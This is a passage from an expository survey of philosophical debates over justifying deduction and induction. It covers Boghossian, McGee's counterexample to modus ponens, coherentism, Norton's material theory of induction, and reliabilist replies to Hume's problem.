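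Boghossian's revised account concerns when people are blameless in having a concept. He thinks a responsible person allows that the theory behind a new word may be false. We can have the concept of a neutrino without believing that neutrinos exist, as long as we accept that if anything fits the physicists' theory, neutrinos do. A careful person could also have introduced "flurg" by saying that if there is a property with the right connections to elliptic curves and modular forms, "flurg" stands for it. Nobody could have derived the theorem from this definition alone. But nobody could introduce "if" this way, because the definition would itself require "if". So we are not to blame for accepting modus ponens outright, and Boghossian concludes that we may use it without an argument.

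Schechter and Enoch doubt that meaning is what justifies our reasoning on this account. They think Boghossian relies on principles about blame, such as that people are not to blame for what they could not avoid and that blameless methods are justified. These principles do not mention meaning, so they should also apply to methods that do not fix the meaning of any word. Schechter and Enoch also object that being blameless in reasoning by modus ponens shows only that we *may* draw its conclusions. Sometimes we *ought* to draw them, and the explanation should be much the same in both cases. Finally, they argue that most of our basic methods don't seem to come with a word whose meaning could justify them. A person can rely on memory, or infer the best explanation of what she sees, without having the concepts of memory or explanation. And someone can have the concept of explanation without tending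 to infer that the best explanation is true.

The objection about other methods limits what Boghossian's approach can do for the wider problem, but it does not refute him, because he was trying only to explain deduction. Strawson's appeal to the meaning of "reasonable" left open whether induction will work, and Boghossian's appeal to the meaning of "if" does not help there either.

### An expert who rejects modus ponens

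The argument from meaning also assumes that anyone who understands "if" is willing to reason by modus ponens. The American logician Vann McGee may be a counterexample. McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, describes opinion polls taken just before the 1980 US presidential election. Ronald Reagan, a Republican, was far ahead of Jimmy Carter, a Democrat. John Anderson, another Republican, was a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe both of these claims:

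1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.

But they had no reason to believe what follows by modus ponens:

3. If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.

If Reagan didn't win, Carter almost certainly would. Suppose Reagan had a 75 per cent chance, Carter 20 per cent and Anderson 5 per cent. Claim 1 is certain because only two Republicans were in the race, and claim 2 has a probability of 80 per cent. But when Reagan loses, Anderson wins only one time in five. So claim 3's low credibility doesn't come from small doubts about the premises adding up.

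In another of McGee's examples, a man sees a large creature struggling in a fisherman's net. He believes that if it is a fish, then if it has lungs, it is a lungfish. He also believes that it is a fish. But he doesn't believe that if it has lungs, it is a lungfish, because lungfish are rare and if it had lungs it would more probably be a porpoise.

All the examples have a conditional inside another conditional. We usually treat "if A, then if B, then C" as equivalent to "if A and B, then C", and claim 1 seems true because it is obvious that if a Republican other than Reagan wins, it will be Anderson. McGee proved that, given some other plausible assumptions, only the truth-table "if" can obey both this principle and modus ponens. The counterexample fails for the truth-table "if", because claim 3 is then true as long as Reagan wins. But McGee thinks this is surely not what the English word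 means. If he is right, the truth-table proof is about a word that logicians defined, and does not show that modus ponens is valid for the ordinary "if". McGee does not dispute modus ponens for simple conditionals, such as the one about the picnic.

Most philosophers still think modus ponens is valid in English, and they have tried to explain McGee's examples in other ways. In *Revisiting McGee's Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, Lo Guercio and Rubin (2024) argue that features of ordinary speech unrelated to validity distort our judgements. For example, "a Republican" can mean either a particular Republican or any Republican. Claim 1 seems to need the second meaning, whereas people accept claim 2 because they have Reagan in mind. This ambiguity could not by itself explain the lungfish example, which contains no such phrase. *From McGee's puzzle to the Lottery Paradox* argues that if it is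 rational to believe whatever is probable enough, modus ponens can lead from rational beliefs to one that isn't rational. This would not show that modus ponens ever leads from truth to falsehood.

Timothy Williamson, a British philosopher, used McGee's example against accounts like Boghossian's, and his argument does not depend on whether McGee was right. *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011) reproduces the argument. If modus ponens fails in the election case, competent speakers are right to reject that inference, so accepting every such inference cannot be necessary for understanding "if". If modus ponens doesn't fail, McGee is mistaken about logic, but nobody could seriously claim that he, a distinguished logician, doesn't understand "if".

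Williamson thinks such cases are common. He imagines a man called Peter who believes that "every F is a G" implies that there are Fs, and who also believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes. Peter therefore denies that every vixen is a vixen. His opinions are strange, but he speaks ordinary English and means by "every" what everyone else means.

Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, answers that an expert can reject an inference on theoretical grounds and still find it compelling when she considers it on its own. For example, she might reject the inference from "Mary ate the apple and the pear" to "Mary ate the apple" because she thinks such inferences fail in quantum mechanics, yet still be inclined to accept it. Williamson objects that in time she might stop finding it compelling. Boghossian replies that if she can no longer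 see why anyone would accept the inference, it isn't clear that she still means by "and" what we do. A child who had never accepted it would not seem to have learned the word.

This is persuasive about "and" but less so about McGee, because people don't find the inference from the polls to claim 3 compelling, and they need no theory to see that it is a bad one. Boghossian would do better to say that only modus ponens for simple conditionals fixes the meaning of "if". McGee accepts that rule, and it is all the child needs to reason about the picnic. But then our understanding of "if" would entitle us to less than the full rule Boghossian set out to justify.

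Others have tried to keep the connection between understanding and justification while allowing that people who understand may disagree. Rattan and Wikforss argue in *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* that Williamson's objections defeat only the most ambitious version of the connection. Boghossian suggests that an expert's understanding may give her a justification that her theoretical doubts keep her from recognizing.

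### From using the rule to knowing that it is valid

Even if understanding "if" entitles us to use modus ponens, we still need to get from there to a justified belief that the rule is valid. In the 1990s Boghossian proposed a direct route, which we can illustrate with "and":

1. If "and" means what it does, the rules that fix its meaning are valid.
2. "And" means what it does.
3. So the rules that fix its meaning are valid.

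Line 2 looks trivial, but a tonk user could claim just as confidently that "tonk" means what it does. She would be wrong, because no meaning makes her rules valid. So it seems that to know line 2, we must already know that the rules for "and" can be valid together. In *Boghossian's Implicit Definition Template*, Baker discusses versions of this objection by BonJour and others. Baker thinks Boghossian can answer them, but that his argument begs the question in a subtler way.

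Ebert (2005), in *Transmission of warrant-failure and the notion of epistemic analyticity*, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. Suppose a Chinese friend assures you that the argument's premises are true of some rule written in Chinese. You could conclude that the rule is valid without knowing what it says. To know a rule of logic, you must understand it. But Boghossian held that understanding a basic logical truth is enough to justify believing it. So once you understand the rule well enough for the argument to help, Ebert says, you already have the justification that the argument was supposed to give you.

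The truth-table proof doesn't depend on a premise about what a word means, but Dogramaci (2010), in *Knowledge of Validity*, finds a different difficulty with it. He doesn't object to using modus ponens before having any belief about its validity, which he thinks can be reasonable. He imagines Sasha, who goes through the proof for one pair of sentences of the forms "P" and "if P, then Q". Because she chose the sentences arbitrarily, she concludes that the same holds for all sentences of these forms, and so that modus ponens is valid.

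Dogramaci compares this with a sensible but invalid rule, by which we infer that m is a G from "99.999% of Fs are G" and "m is an F". The rule can lead from truths to a falsehood. More than 99.999% of people are not Ringo Starr, and Ringo Starr is a person, so by the rule we would infer that Ringo Starr is not Ringo Starr. Suppose Sasha hasn't thought of this example. She considers an arbitrary case in which both premises are true. She knows from their meaning that m is an F and that 99.999% of Fs are G. She then uses the rule itself to infer that m is a G. Since the case was arbitrary, she concludes that the rule is valid.

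Sasha's conclusion is false, although each step of her reasoning has a counterpart in the proof of modus ponens. Dogramaci locates the mistake in her final generalisation. If a form of reasoning nearly always works, we can reasonably rely on it in any one case, but we can't conclude that it works in all of them. If each of 100,000 independent conclusions has a 99.999% probability of being true, the probability that they are all true is only about 37%. So Sasha may generalise from an arbitrary case only if she recognises that her earlier steps preserve truth in every case. Because the proof of modus ponens uses modus ponens in an earlier step, she must already recognise that modus ponens preserves truth in every case before she can generalise, and the proof adds nothing.

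Boghossian's proviso excludes the 99.999% rule, since no meaning we could give the percentage would make the rule valid while leaving room for exceptions. But Sasha cannot tell from this when she may generalise. Dogramaci argues that even a reliabilist should want her to be sensitive to when she may, because she would often be wrong if she generalised after using every sensible rule.

A defender of the proof could say that Sasha is sensitive by habit to whether a step preserves truth. Mathematics students generalise after using modus ponens and hesitate after using statistics, often without any thought about truth-preservation. Dogramaci doubts that anything short of a belief, or a similar attitude, could keep track of whether a step preserves truth, but he does not show that a habit couldn't. If a habit is enough, Sasha could learn from the proof that modus ponens is valid; otherwise, she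 must know this without inferring it. Dogramaci favours the view that she knows it without inference and mentions intuition as a possible source, which raises again BonJour's difficulty in explaining how anyone could simply see that a rule is valid.

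## The view that principles justify one another

Dogramaci suspects that Sasha knows modus ponens to be valid without inferring it from anything. Coherentists think that people don't need such knowledge, because beliefs and principles can justify one another. This looks like the circular reasoning that Aristotle dismissed because it would let anyone prove anything, so coherentists have to explain why their circles are better.

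### Neurath's ship

In the 1920s and 1930s the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, tried to work out how science rests on observation. One member, Rudolf Carnap, suggested that science starts from "protocol sentences", which record what somebody observed at a certain time and need no checking. Another, the Austrian social scientist Otto Neurath, thought that science had no such starting point. Neurath (1932), in *Protocol Sentences*, compared us to sailors who can never take their ship apart in dry dock and must rebuild it on the open sea, where they can replace any plank but only while standing on others.

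Neurath allowed scientists to discard even observation reports. He imagined a scholar, Kalon, who writes with both hands at once. Kalon's left hand writes that he saw only a table in the room, while his right hand writes that he saw only a bird. We can't accept both reports, and we may not be able to tell which one to drop. Neurath also imagined a sorting machine whose gears are the laws and reports that scientists already accept. When someone feeds in a report that contradicts them, a bell rings, and the scientists must either replace the report or rebuild the machine.

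Quine later extended the image of the ship to logic. Zovko and Renić (2024), in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, object that shipbuilders can replace a hull plank by plank only in a dock, not at sea. Their objection is about ships, but it raises a fair question about how many of our beliefs must stay fixed while we revise the others. Anyone who uses the sorting machine, for example, needs some logic to tell when two sentences contradict each other.

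### Adjusting rules and inferences to each other

Goodman's 1955 proposal, which Besson used against Boghossian, describes a similar kind of repair. We test rules against the inferences we accept, and if the two conflict, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep. Suppose a student reasons by modus morons because it has often given her true conclusions. When she infers from a wet street that it rained, and then finds a burst water main, she gives up the rule. A gambler who feels that tails is due after five heads might give up the inference instead, because he is more confident that a fair coin's past tosses don't affect the next one.

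Goodman admitted that justifying rules and inferences by their agreement with each other looks "flagrantly circular", but he thought the circle was virtuous and that this agreement was all the justification either needed. John Rawls later named the agreement "reflective equilibrium" and used the method in ethics.

Goodman's method has an advantage over the truth-table proof, which Haack showed to be no better than the matching proof of modus morons. Most people who compare the two rules with the inferences they accept will keep modus ponens and drop modus morons. But the result depends on what people accept. The American philosopher Stephen Stich, who rejects Goodman's test, and the psychologist Richard Nisbett argued that some people accept bad rules even after reflection. They cited a nineteenth-century logic textbook which taught that the longer a die goes without landing on a given face,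 the more likely that face becomes. The textbook's writer made inferences that agreed with this rule, so he seems to pass Goodman's test.

Rawls's version of the method is more demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it requires people to consider every description they might plausibly conform their judgements to, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments. The textbook writer had presumably not done that, and a good course in probability might have changed his mind. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) simulated a formal model of the process on a computer and found that mutual adjustment can improve the commitments a person starts with. This is encouraging for people whose starting commitments are mostly sensible. But a counter-inductivist can listen to every argument from experience and stay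 in equilibrium, because he weighs those arguments by his own rule.

### BonJour's coherentism

BonJour was a coherentist before he defended rational insight. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) he held that people are justified in a belief only if they themselves have a reason to think it likely to be true. He therefore argued against foundationalism, much as Klein does, that if a believer has a reason to think beliefs with some special feature are usually true, that reason supports those beliefs, so they aren't foundations.

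The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, by Erik Olsson, explains that BonJour rejected the assumption that reasons run in a line, rather than concluding that they run in a circle. He held that a whole system of beliefs is justified if it is coherent enough, and that a particular belief is justified because it belongs to such a system. A coherent system has to be consistent. It becomes more coherent as its beliefs support one another more strongly, and less coherent if it falls into unconnected parts or contains unexplained anomalies. BonJour said little about how to weigh these standards when one system does better on some and another on others.

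All of these standards presuppose logic. We have to reason to find out whether beliefs are consistent or whether one supports another, and someone who reasons by modus morons will see support where there is none. BonJour therefore applied coherentism only to beliefs about the world, and held even in 1985 that we know logic by rational insight. A coherentist about logic must let us use logic to judge whether our logic coheres with everything else we believe. This justification is rule-circular, so it needs a defence like Boghossian's.

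### Coherent systems that are false

The philosopher Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, objected that if coherence were the only test, a consistent fairy tale would be as good as a historical report. For example, if we build the gears of Neurath's machine from a long and careful novel about an imaginary town, the bell will ring when somebody correctly reports that the town does not exist. Philosophers call this the isolation objection. Coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it seems to guarantee nothing about how those beliefs relate to the world.

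For every coherent system, there also seems to be an equally coherent one that contradicts it. The counter-inductivist's beliefs about the sunrise, his method and its long record of failure can support one another as well as ours do. Some coherentists reply that he is justified in his beliefs and we are justified in ours, given what else each of us believes. That may be right about two people with very different evidence. But if coherence justifies contradictory systems equally, the coherence of our own system is no sign that it is true.

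BonJour tried to meet both objections by giving a special role to beliefs that simply occur to us, as when we look at a desk and find ourselves believing there is a red book on it. He required a justified system to treat many such beliefs as reliable, so nobody could satisfy his theory by ignoring observation. He argued that if a system stays coherent for a long time while new observations keep arriving, the best explanation is that it is roughly true. This rules out the novel, which would soon clash with what visitors to the region saw. But his argument, like his later one for induction, relies on inference to the best explanation. BonJour eventually gave up coherentism.

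In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, a 2008 essay, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a more informal version of the view. He thinks we should examine our methods of reasoning using those same methods, since we have no others. He expects the future to resemble the past because that expectation has usually worked, and because he can see how evolution might have produced brains that learn this way. He admits that this is a loop, but distinguishes it from refusing to examine an assumption, because a person who keeps examining an assumption may find that it fails by their own standards.

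Yudkowsky agrees that most circular arguments are worthless. Suppose a sheet of paper says that everything written on it is true, and also that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. If we could learn about helium by trusting the paper, we could learn about the whole universe without observing it. Our beliefs differ from the paper because natural selection would have weeded out animals whose expectations kept failing, while nothing we know of would have made the paper match the world. However, we know about natural selection only through inductive reasoning, and Yudkowsky's only test for separating good circular arguments from bad ones is common sense.

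### When agreement is evidence

Coherentists often compare beliefs to witnesses. If several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, we tend to believe it, even if we would not have believed any of them alone. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis made this comparison in 1946, but he insisted that each witness must have at least a little initial credibility. BonJour replied that witnesses need no initial credibility as long as they are independent.

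We can test this with a small calculation. One of ten suspects committed a crime, and each is equally likely to be guilty. Two witnesses each name one suspect, without influencing each other. A mistaken witness is equally likely to name any of the nine innocent suspects.

Suppose that each witness is right 10% of the time, which is no better than picking one of the ten suspects at random. Both name the culprit in 10% of 10% of cases, or 1%. Both name any particular innocent suspect in 1% of cases too, and there are nine of them, so the witnesses agree on an innocent person in 9% of cases. When they agree, they are therefore right 10% of the time, the same as either witness alone, so their agreement is no evidence of who the culprit is.

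Now suppose that each witness is right 30% of the time. Both name the culprit in 9% of cases. Each names a particular innocent person about 7.8% of the time, so both name that person about 0.6% of the time, which comes to 5.4% over nine innocent people. They therefore agree in 14.4% of cases and are right in 9%, so when they agree, they are right about 62% of the time, compared with 30% for a single witness.

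| Each witness is right | Both name the culprit | Both name the same innocent person | Chance they are right, if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 0.25% | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| 30% | 9% | 5.4% | 62% |
| 50% | 25% | 2.8% | 90% |

If a hundred witnesses drew names from hats and all happened to agree, the probability that the person they named was guilty would still be 10%. Agreement among witnesses who do worse than chance makes the person they name less likely to be guilty.

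Michael Huemer argued in 1997 that agreement between independent reports is no evidence for a claim if each report is no evidence by itself, and Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. A report is no evidence for a claim if it is equally probable whether the claim is true or false. The probability of getting two independent reports is the product of their separate probabilities, so it is also the same whether the claim is true or false. If each report is some evidence by itself, the two together are stronger evidence.

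The proof depends on a strict kind of independence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both witnesses are honest and always right, and otherwise both are liars who each name an innocent person at random. A single report is still right only 10% of the time. But honest witnesses always agree, whereas liars agree only one time in nine, so if these two agree, the chance that they are right is 50%. BonJour could point to cases like this. Agreement raises the probability in these cases because we started by giving some probability to both witnesses being honest, and a coherentist who wants coherence alone to provide justification has to explain where that probability came from.

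Even when reports have some credibility, the more coherent set isn't always the more probable. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that this holds for every measure of coherence, even if the reports are independent and the sets being compared come from equally reliable sources. They constructed two sets of claims and showed that one is more likely to be true if the sources are fairly unreliable, while the other is more likely to be true if they are more reliable. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other is more probable at some level of reliability. Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 by a different method. Coherence can still be a useful guide. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, the more coherent set was also the more probable in most cases, on almost all the measures that philosophers have seriously proposed.

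So coherence can increase credibility, but it doesn't create it. Goodman's mutual adjustment can strengthen our trust in modus ponens if the particular inferences we accept already deserve some trust. Weak foundationalists think that they do, and that coherence adds the rest. They still need to explain where the initial credibility comes from. We can't use the witness calculation to explain this, because the calculation itself relies on logic and probability.

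### Norton's material theory of induction

The philosopher of science John Norton has worked out the idea of mutual support in most detail for science. Norton (2014), in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, argues that there are no universal rules of induction. If some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we may infer that all samples do. If some samples of wax melt at 91°C, we may not infer that all wax does, although the two inferences have the same form. The fact that samples of one chemical element generally share their physical properties justifies the inference about bismuth. No such fact holds of waxes, which are mixtures of many kinds. The conclusion about bismuth could still be false, because some elements come in several forms, as carbon does in graphite and diamond.

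Norton calls this the material theory of induction, and he extends it to probabilistic reasoning, which he thinks is sound only where the facts make it so. He argues that if there are no universal rules of induction, nobody has to justify one, so Hume's problem does not arise in its usual form. We still have to justify the fact about chemical elements, which chemists and physicists established by further inductions. Other facts licensed those inductions, and so on. Sober, who had also held that different inferences rely on different assumptions, thought this series still gave the sceptic what he wanted. Norton thinks that following the series only leads us through the facts of science, which support one another.

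His clearest example is the dating of ancient objects. Living things take in radioactive carbon, which decays after they die, so the amount left in a wooden beam indicates roughly when the tree died. Archaeologists use this method to check dates worked out from historical evidence, and they use objects of known date to calibrate it. As with the witnesses, each method has some credibility of its own, and the two would seldom agree by accident, so their agreement is good evidence for both.

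Norton (2024), in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, compares science to an arch. Each stone in a tower rests on the stones below it, but a stone high in an arch also needs the stones above it to stay up. Masons hold up the stones of an arch with wooden scaffolding until the last one is in place, and Norton thinks scientists use hypotheses in the same way. In a 2025 summary of the book, Norton says that a scientist who relies on an unsupported hypothesis takes on an "inductive debt", meaning that somebody must later find independent support for the hypothesis. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy estimated the distances of the planets by assuming that the spheres carrying them were packed as closely as possible. Nobody found independent support for that assumption, and the estimates failed with it. Copernicus's hypothesis that the planets circle the sun also yielded distances,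 and Newton's mechanics later supported it.

### How the arch could get started

Thomas Kelly objected that, on an early version of Norton's theory, nobody could ever make a first induction. If we can learn something by induction only when we already know the general fact that licenses the inference, then a person who knows only what she has observed knows no such fact and can't learn one by induction. John Worrall raised much the same objection. Norton concedes in his book that they were right to press him and that his original answer was inadequate.

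He later answered that the objection treats science as a tower, in which general claims may draw support only from claims closer to observation. He also doubts that anyone has ever known only what they observed, since even understanding "the ball is red" requires knowing something general about balls and colours. Nobody knows how our remote ancestors first came to reason. Kelly joked that the puzzle resembles the one about the chicken and the egg, and Norton took up the comparison, saying that if we go back far enough, we find creatures that were not quite chickens hatching from things that were not quite eggs.

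This answers the historical question well, but the same difficulty arises for the finished arch. According to the material theory, an observation supports a hypothesis only if some other fact links the two. If every general fact in science began as a hypothesis, scientists have justified each one by relying on others that began the same way. Norton replies that a circle is harmful only if it leads to contradictions or leaves the facts undetermined, and that scientists can usually repair either fault by revising a claim or finding new evidence. He compares harmless circles of support with Maxwell's equations, in which a changing electric field affects the magnetic field and a changing magnetic field affects the electric one. The comparison doesn't help much, because two fields can influence each other without either being our reason for believing in the other.

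De Grefte's *Epistemic Benefits of the Material Theory of Induction* accepts that Norton escapes Hume's problem, but argues that he does so because his theory is externalist, not because it relies on facts about particular subjects such as bismuth. On Norton's theory, an inference about bismuth is good because elements are uniform, whether or not the person making the inference knows this. Most people who believe that water boils at 100°C could not state the fact that justifies their belief, yet they seem justified in holding it. De Grefte points out that reliabilists also let justification depend on facts the believer may not know, so they escape Hume's problem just as easily, without giving up universal rules. Kelly had similarly argued that if the facts alone were enough, anyone could say that ordinary induction is justified because we happen to live in a world where it works.

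Norton could instead require that people know the facts. In *A Tale of Two Nortons*, Skeels replies that coherence might then justify our belief in those facts. But Skeels objects that Hume asked what justifies us in making inductive inferences, whereas coherentists have told us only about beliefs.

Norton's book answers such critics by separating the logic of induction from the theory of justified belief. His theory concerns which propositions support which, regardless of what anyone believes, so he calls its resemblance to coherentism superficial. This separation makes the theory clearer but less of an answer to Hume, who wanted to know what reason we have to expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us. Someone could accept everything Norton says about support among propositions and still wonder whether she is justified in believing the supporting propositions.

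### Rival arches

If facts license inductions, two systems that conflict about the facts will also conflict about which inductions are good. Norton argues that such a rivalry can't last. When new evidence favours one system, it gains facts that license further inferences, and the other loses some. The advantage grows until one system collapses. His example is dowsing, the practice of searching for water with a forked stick, whose defenders and critics argued for four centuries. The critics' successes reinforced one another, and dowsing ended up as a pseudoscience. Norton also describes four ways of predicting share prices that rest on incompatible assumptions. All four survive, but he thinks only one would if investors took proper notice of the evidence.

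This is a good explanation of why mature sciences rarely have serious competitors. It is less clear that the winner must be the true system, because a false theory with a lucky early lead would also benefit from the way advantages grow. Norton can answer that later evidence may still overturn the winner, as happens in scientific revolutions.

The argument also depends on the rivals disagreeing about something we can check. Norton says that the reasoning of conspiracy theorists, who treat the absence of evidence for a plot as proof of a perfect cover-up, soon fails in everyday life. But we can combine laws that change at midnight tonight, which were already a problem for Popper and BonJour, into a rival that has not failed anywhere. In this arch, elements share their properties until midnight, planets follow their present orbits until midnight, and so on. The restricted facts support one another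 just as the originals do. Before midnight no evidence can favour either arch, so the process that Norton describes never begins.

Norton also replies that only true facts license inferences, so at most one of the two arches licenses any inference about tomorrow. That is correct, and if ours is the true one, our predictions are good. But we would need to know before midnight which arch is true, and the mutual support among the stones is the same in both.

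## The view that reliability is enough

Reliabilists think that we can be justified in our predictions about tomorrow without first knowing which arch is true. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the best-known version of the view in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He pointed out that the ways of forming beliefs that we criticise, such as guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation, often lead to error, while those we approve of, such as careful looking and sound reasoning, mostly lead to truth. He concluded that a belief is justified by the reliability of the process that produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* calls this theory "process reliabilism".

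Inferences need a separate condition, because even perfect reasoning can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. Goldman required only that an inference be *conditionally* reliable, meaning that it usually yields true conclusions when its premises are true. An inferred belief is justified if the inference is conditionally reliable and the beliefs it starts from are justified.

Suppose a woman expects the next loaf to nourish her because earlier loaves did. On Goldman's theory, her expectation is justified if her beliefs about the earlier loaves are justified and induction is in fact conditionally reliable. Nobody needs to have shown that it is reliable. Reliabilists therefore reject step 10 of Hume's argument, that an inference is justified only if some reasoning leads from its premises to its conclusion. They also change the problem to whether induction usually works, which is a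 question about the world, like whether a certain thermometer is accurate.

The British philosopher David Papineau defends a similar account of knowledge in *Reliabilism, Induction, and Scepticism*. He starts from Bernard Williams's question of why people want knowledge as well as true beliefs. We can't remove our errors by searching our beliefs for false ones, since each belief seems true to us, so we have to prevent errors by getting our beliefs from sources that generally produce truths. Papineau infers that knowledge is what such sources give us, and that it doesn't require certainty, because a source that would mislead us in some other possible world does us no harm in this one. If a forecasting method is right only 95 per cent of the time, we should be 95 per cent confident in its forecasts.

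### An inductive argument that induction is reliable

James Van Cleve used this theory in *Reliability, Justification, and the Problem of Induction* (1984) to defend an argument much like Black's:

1. Most of the inductive inferences I have drawn from true premises have had true conclusions.
2. So most inductive inferences from true premises have true conclusions.

Like Black's argument, this one is rule-circular but not premise-circular. But by reliabilist standards, the arguer needs only to be justified in believing line 1 and to use a method that is in fact reliable. So if induction is reliable, she can begin with no justified belief about its reliability and end with one.

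The premise may also depend on induction. If one of her past conclusions was that all copper conducts electricity, she can't have checked every piece of copper. Papineau, following Van Cleve, answers that if she may use induction to reach line 2, she may also use it to reach line 1.

Reliabilists can also exclude the rules that cause trouble for other defenders of circular arguments. Giaquinto's snow rule leads from countless truths to a falsehood, since some snow is grey with soot, so an argument that uses it justifies nothing. Modus morons and counter-induction fail for the same reason, if they are as unreliable as we think. Boghossian wanted a restriction on rule-circular arguments that we could support independently of the results it gives. Reliabilists have one, because they already require every process that justifies a belief to be reliable.

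However, reliability is too weak a restriction for arguments about validity, because some rules, such as Dogramaci's 99.999% rule, are highly reliable but not valid.

Papineau thinks Van Cleve was wrong to suggest that reliabilists need not defend the reliability of induction. The woman with the loaf needn't defend it, but philosophers who say that induction yields knowledge *because* it is reliable have made a factual claim, and others can reasonably ask them to support it. Papineau thinks the inductive argument supports it. Like Black, he intends the argument only for people who already reason inductively and have found nothing wrong with doing so. In his view, philosophers expect a good argument to persuade every thinking being only because they still assume knowledge requires certainty. He adds that anyone who rejects all rule-circular arguments should distrust deduction too.

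His argument therefore reassures people who had no serious doubts. Evans and Thébault (2020), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, agree that an argument of this kind gives an inductive sceptic no reason to accept induction. They think one sort of induction can still support another for somebody who doubts only the second. For example, a person who trusts the past as a guide to the future, but doubts that distant things resemble nearby ones, can learn that distant things have usually resembled nearby ones in the past.

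### Which process has to be reliable

If "induction" means inferring that all As are B whenever all observed As have been B, it isn't reliable. Papineau cites Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expected food every day until the farmer killed it. He also cites Goodman, who showed that every true generalisation has infinitely many false rivals that fit the same observations, such as the midnight law about bread.

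Papineau's solution is that scientists mostly reason by eliminating alternatives. Suppose that only a virus could cause chickenpox, and that doctors find patients who lack every suspected virus except one. They can conclude that this virus is the cause without seeing thousands of cases. The inference is reliable because the cause really is one of the candidates. Doctors can learn the cause without knowing this, but a philosopher who calls their method reliable must know it, presumably from a further inference. Papineau suggests that this series of inferences ends in basic physics. Physicists consider only theories that are simple in a certain technical sense. They conclude by this method that the basic constituents of the world are simple in that sense, and this conclusion explains why the method works.

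He offers this tentatively. It gives physicists a method that supports itself, but other people could have one too. People who considered only theories on which the laws of nature change at midnight would conclude that the world has such laws, and this would explain to them why their method works. Reliabilists can say that at most one of the two methods is reliable, but they can't tell which from the fact that each supports itself.

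A related difficulty is that every belief comes from many kinds of process at once. Alston (1986), writing mainly about the senses, gives the example of a person who sees a tree close by. We can describe the process as forming a belief about a tree, a nearby tree, or physical surroundings in general, and each of these processes may be reliable to a different degree. Likewise, the woman with the loaf is expecting bread, food and things in general to behave as they have before. Reliabilists can't say whether she is justified until they can say which description counts. Papineau suggests describing processes by the features that explain why people adopted them. That would rule out some artificial descriptions, though he offers it only as a first approximation.

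Whether induction is reliable also depends on which period we count. Suppose nature has been orderly until today and will be chaotic from tomorrow. If we count all of time, everyone who has ever used induction may have been unjustified because of events that hadn't happened yet. If we count only the conditions people have lived in so far, induction is reliable, and the woman is justified tonight in a belief that will prove false tomorrow. The second choice fits our ordinary judgements better, but then the reliability of induction doesn't settle Hume's question about the future.

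### Checking the senses by using the senses

Alston illustrates the circle with an example. You look out of the kitchen window and believe that there is a goldfinch outside. Someone who wants to check your belief can look too, but then she is relying on her own eyes. She could set up a camera, but somebody would have to look at the photographs. Even if ecologists could predict where birds go well enough for her to work out where the goldfinch was, their science would be based on observations.

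Less direct arguments have the same problem. We might say that our senses must be accurate because they let us predict and control events, and because different observers generally agree. But we use our eyes to find out whether a prediction came true, and our ears to find out what other observers report.

Alston calls an argument for the reliability of a source of belief epistemically circular when we have to rely on that source to obtain the premises. This differs from Van Cleve's argument, which relies on induction in the step to its conclusion. Suppose we check a large sample of perceptual beliefs and find that 97 per cent are true. "The senses are reliable" is not one of our premises, but in accepting those premises we have acted as if it were true. Alston thinks it plausible that we can defend perception, memory, introspection, deduction and induction only in this way.

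He denies that this stops the argument from justifying its conclusion. He suggests that if it looks to you as if there is a goldfinch, and you have no good reason to doubt it, you are justified in believing that there is one. You don't also need to be justified in believing that your eyes are reliable. If so, you can have justified premises before you have a justified belief that your senses are reliable, and can acquire that belief from the argument. Some philosophers do impose the extra requirement, and Alston replies that it would lead to a regress. If how things look isn't enough without a justified belief that looks are reliable, then the two together shouldn't be enough without a justified belief that the combination is reliable, and so on.

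An argument of this kind can't persuade someone who doesn't trust the senses at all, but it can help a person who relies on them every day and wonders whether she has any reason to. Alston also accepts a more serious limit. If she wants to *show* that she is justified, and to show the same for every premise she uses, she will soon have to defend the principle about how things look. Alston thinks that principle can be true only if the senses are reliable, so she will need the claim she set out to defend as a premise. He compares justifying a belief to tying something down with a rope. We can tie it as firmly as we like, but we can't also tie down that rope, and the rope that holds it, and so on. He concludes that nobody can justify everything at once, but that this doesn't limit what people can know.

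According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, many people feel that something is wrong with such arguments, yet many current theories of knowledge allow us to learn from them. Alston himself became less satisfied, observing in *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993) that he had shown only that *if* the senses are reliable, we can use their record to show that they are. The same is true of any source whose results we check against its own results, including a crystal ball, so the conditional doesn't help us tell which sources to trust.

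### Stroud's complaint and Sosa's two levels

Barry Stroud, a Canadian philosopher, made this a general complaint against externalism. He thought philosophers want to understand how they know anything at all about the world. An externalist can say that if her theory is true and her beliefs come from reliable processes, then she has knowledge. Stroud argued in *Understanding Human Knowledge in General* (1989) that this leaves her no better off than someone who understands how she would know things if a certain story were true. If we ask whether we know that induction will work, and the answer is that we do if it is reliable, we still have to ask whether it is reliable.

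Reliabilists can go beyond the claim that induction justifies beliefs if it is reliable. Van Cleve concludes that it is reliable, and if he is right, anyone who reasons as he does is justified in dropping the "if". Stroud can reply that a counter-inductivist will drop his own "if" just as confidently, and that neither can tell by reflection which of them is right.

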